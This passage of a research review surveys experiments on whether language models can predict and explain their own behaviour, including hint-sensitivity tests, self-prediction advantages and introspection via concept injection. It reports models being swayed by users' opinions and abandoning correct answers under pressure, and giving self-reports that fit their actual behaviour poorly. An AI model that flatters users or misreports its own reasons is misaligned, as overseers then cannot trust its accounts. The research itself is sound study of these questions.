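Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims about each model's own behaviour as training data, with about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. Each model saw its own transcript and answered Yes or No to whether an edit would change its behaviour. Qwen3.5-397B had carried out the investigations itself, so it couldn't simply be learning from a stronger model.

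They then tested both models on hints, which had not been part of the training. In one test, users asked whether somebody in a story had behaved badly and added their own opinion. In the other, exam questions came with a cue such as the professor's view. Each test had 150 cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer and 150 in which it hadn't. The table shows accuracy, calculated from the paper's reported rates of correct and incorrect Yes answers.

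| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, reading the same transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Training helped in every case, but it took a model past Opus only once. Before training, the small model answered that nearly every hint had mattered, while the large one usually answered that none had. Even after training, the large model identified only 11% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict. As with other Yes/No questions, part of the problem was a misplaced threshold between Yes and No, and the models ranked the cases better than their accuracy suggests. On new CHIVE investigations, including some with transcripts from an unfamiliar source, both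 trained models came within 0.03 of Opus's AUROC.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described effects that were often wrong. The models Mayne and colleagues tested gave more useful explanations, perhaps because it is easier to explain a choice about a patient with a short list of attributes than a strange mistake in a long conversation.

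Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeating the experiment with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model did as well as the model the claims were about, apparently because both had learned how such systems tend to behave.

### When a model has an advantage over outsiders

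*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models predicted their own behaviour better than another model trained on the same facts did. Models were asked about features of replies they hadn't yet written, such as the second character of their continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", and had to answer without written reasoning. After training on its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B answered 48.5% of such questions correctly on new tasks, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on the same facts about Llama. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time, so the difference can't come from one model simply being better.

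When researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions about its own behaviour partly changed too. They matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the further training had included no questions about GPT-4o itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may begin to compute its reply, such as "Fuji", and then read off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It may also explain why models had no advantage on CHIVE, where a model would have to simulate a long response to an edited prompt before answering Yes or No. A model that simulates itself learns what it would do, which helps it answer a counterfactual question, but not why it would do it.

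On questions closer to the hint tests, the advantage disappeared. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether hints or challenges from the user would sway it, and GPT-4o predicted the same about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues note that another group found a self-advantage for hints using the same two small models, but can't explain the difference. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage in its own cross-model tests.

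Even if a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does, it may not be introspecting. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that the advantage may reflect differences in how the two models were built or trained. A model might predict any sufficiently similar model just as well, and it is more similar to itself than to any other model.

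*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares 12 models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour in nine kinds of test, such as how often they abandon a correct answer under pressure. When asked about themselves in general terms, the models did little better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But their answers about how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on those questions predicted each model's own behaviour slightly better (0.28).

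The average of other models' answers about themselves did even better (0.35), but averaging removes noise, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the single model. In a fairer comparison, a model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Recent large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no clear improvement. Asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general did lower how often the models reported harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points.

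### The smallest change that would have mattered

A doctor might ask a model what would have to be different about a patient for it to predict a low risk of heart disease. This is harder than judging a proposed edit, because the model has to find where its own prediction changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on simple versions of such tasks. In one, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find exactly where its predictions changed.

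When the models could suggest any change on the income task, their suggestions reversed the prediction 97% of the time, but the changes were usually much larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest house available. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, success on the income task fell to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change 15% of the time.

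Unstable predictions don't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded Llama 3.3 70B's income task in 50 ways, 91% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. Some models measured the size of a change poorly, but o3 did this perfectly. In the 30 samples of reasoning the researchers read from a DeepSeek model, it treated the predictions as if some other system had made them. Telling it to predict its own responses raised its success on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

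### Correct reports that bypass the state

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. For example, it chose between flats as Macbeth, according to random weights for features such as ceiling height. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The weights the model later reported correlated at 0.54 with those behind its choices, compared with 0.10 before it was trained on the choices. Training it to report the weights for half the characters raised the correlation to 0.74 for the other half. This training also raised the correlation for preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71. Even so, a correct self-report may not depend on the internal state it describes.

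These reports imply answers to counterfactual questions, such as whether Macbeth would have chosen the other flat had its ceilings been lower. But training on the choices might have separately taught GPT-4o to choose flats with low ceilings for Macbeth and to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The report would then be right even if it didn't depend on whatever drives the model's choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An intervention changes the internal state and also produces a matching report, but the state doesn't cause the report. Such a report may stop being accurate in new situations, where the state changes but the learned description doesn't.

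To rule this out, researchers need an intervention that changes the model's internal state but couldn't plausibly produce the right report unless the model noticed the change. Morris and Plunkett point to an experiment in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's hidden states and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Naming capital letters proves little, because the vector may simply make the model talk about them. But a vector for capital letters shouldn't make the model say that somebody has injected a thought unless it has noticed the change.

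A commenter on their post objected that the model might say Yes just because that would let it mention the concept. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that a model answering No could also talk about a concept of its choice, and got similar results. Injection might also make a model more likely to say Yes to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* checks this by injecting the same vector before an unrelated factual question whose correct answer is No. The paper concludes that current open models don't pass the tests needed to show introspection.

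A similar experiment could test reports about hints. Researchers would block the professor's influence on the model's answer while leaving the model able to read and repeat what the professor said. They would keep the transcript, including the written answer, the same and ask again whether removing the hint would change the model's response. If the report depends on the hint's actual influence, it should change from Yes to No. If it stays at Yes, the model is probably inferring from the text that such a hint would sway a model like itself, as Opus does when it reads the transcript. Researchers would also need to keep the surrounding text fixed, because *Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) found in three open models that changing the examples in a prompt can change the report even when the intervention is the same.
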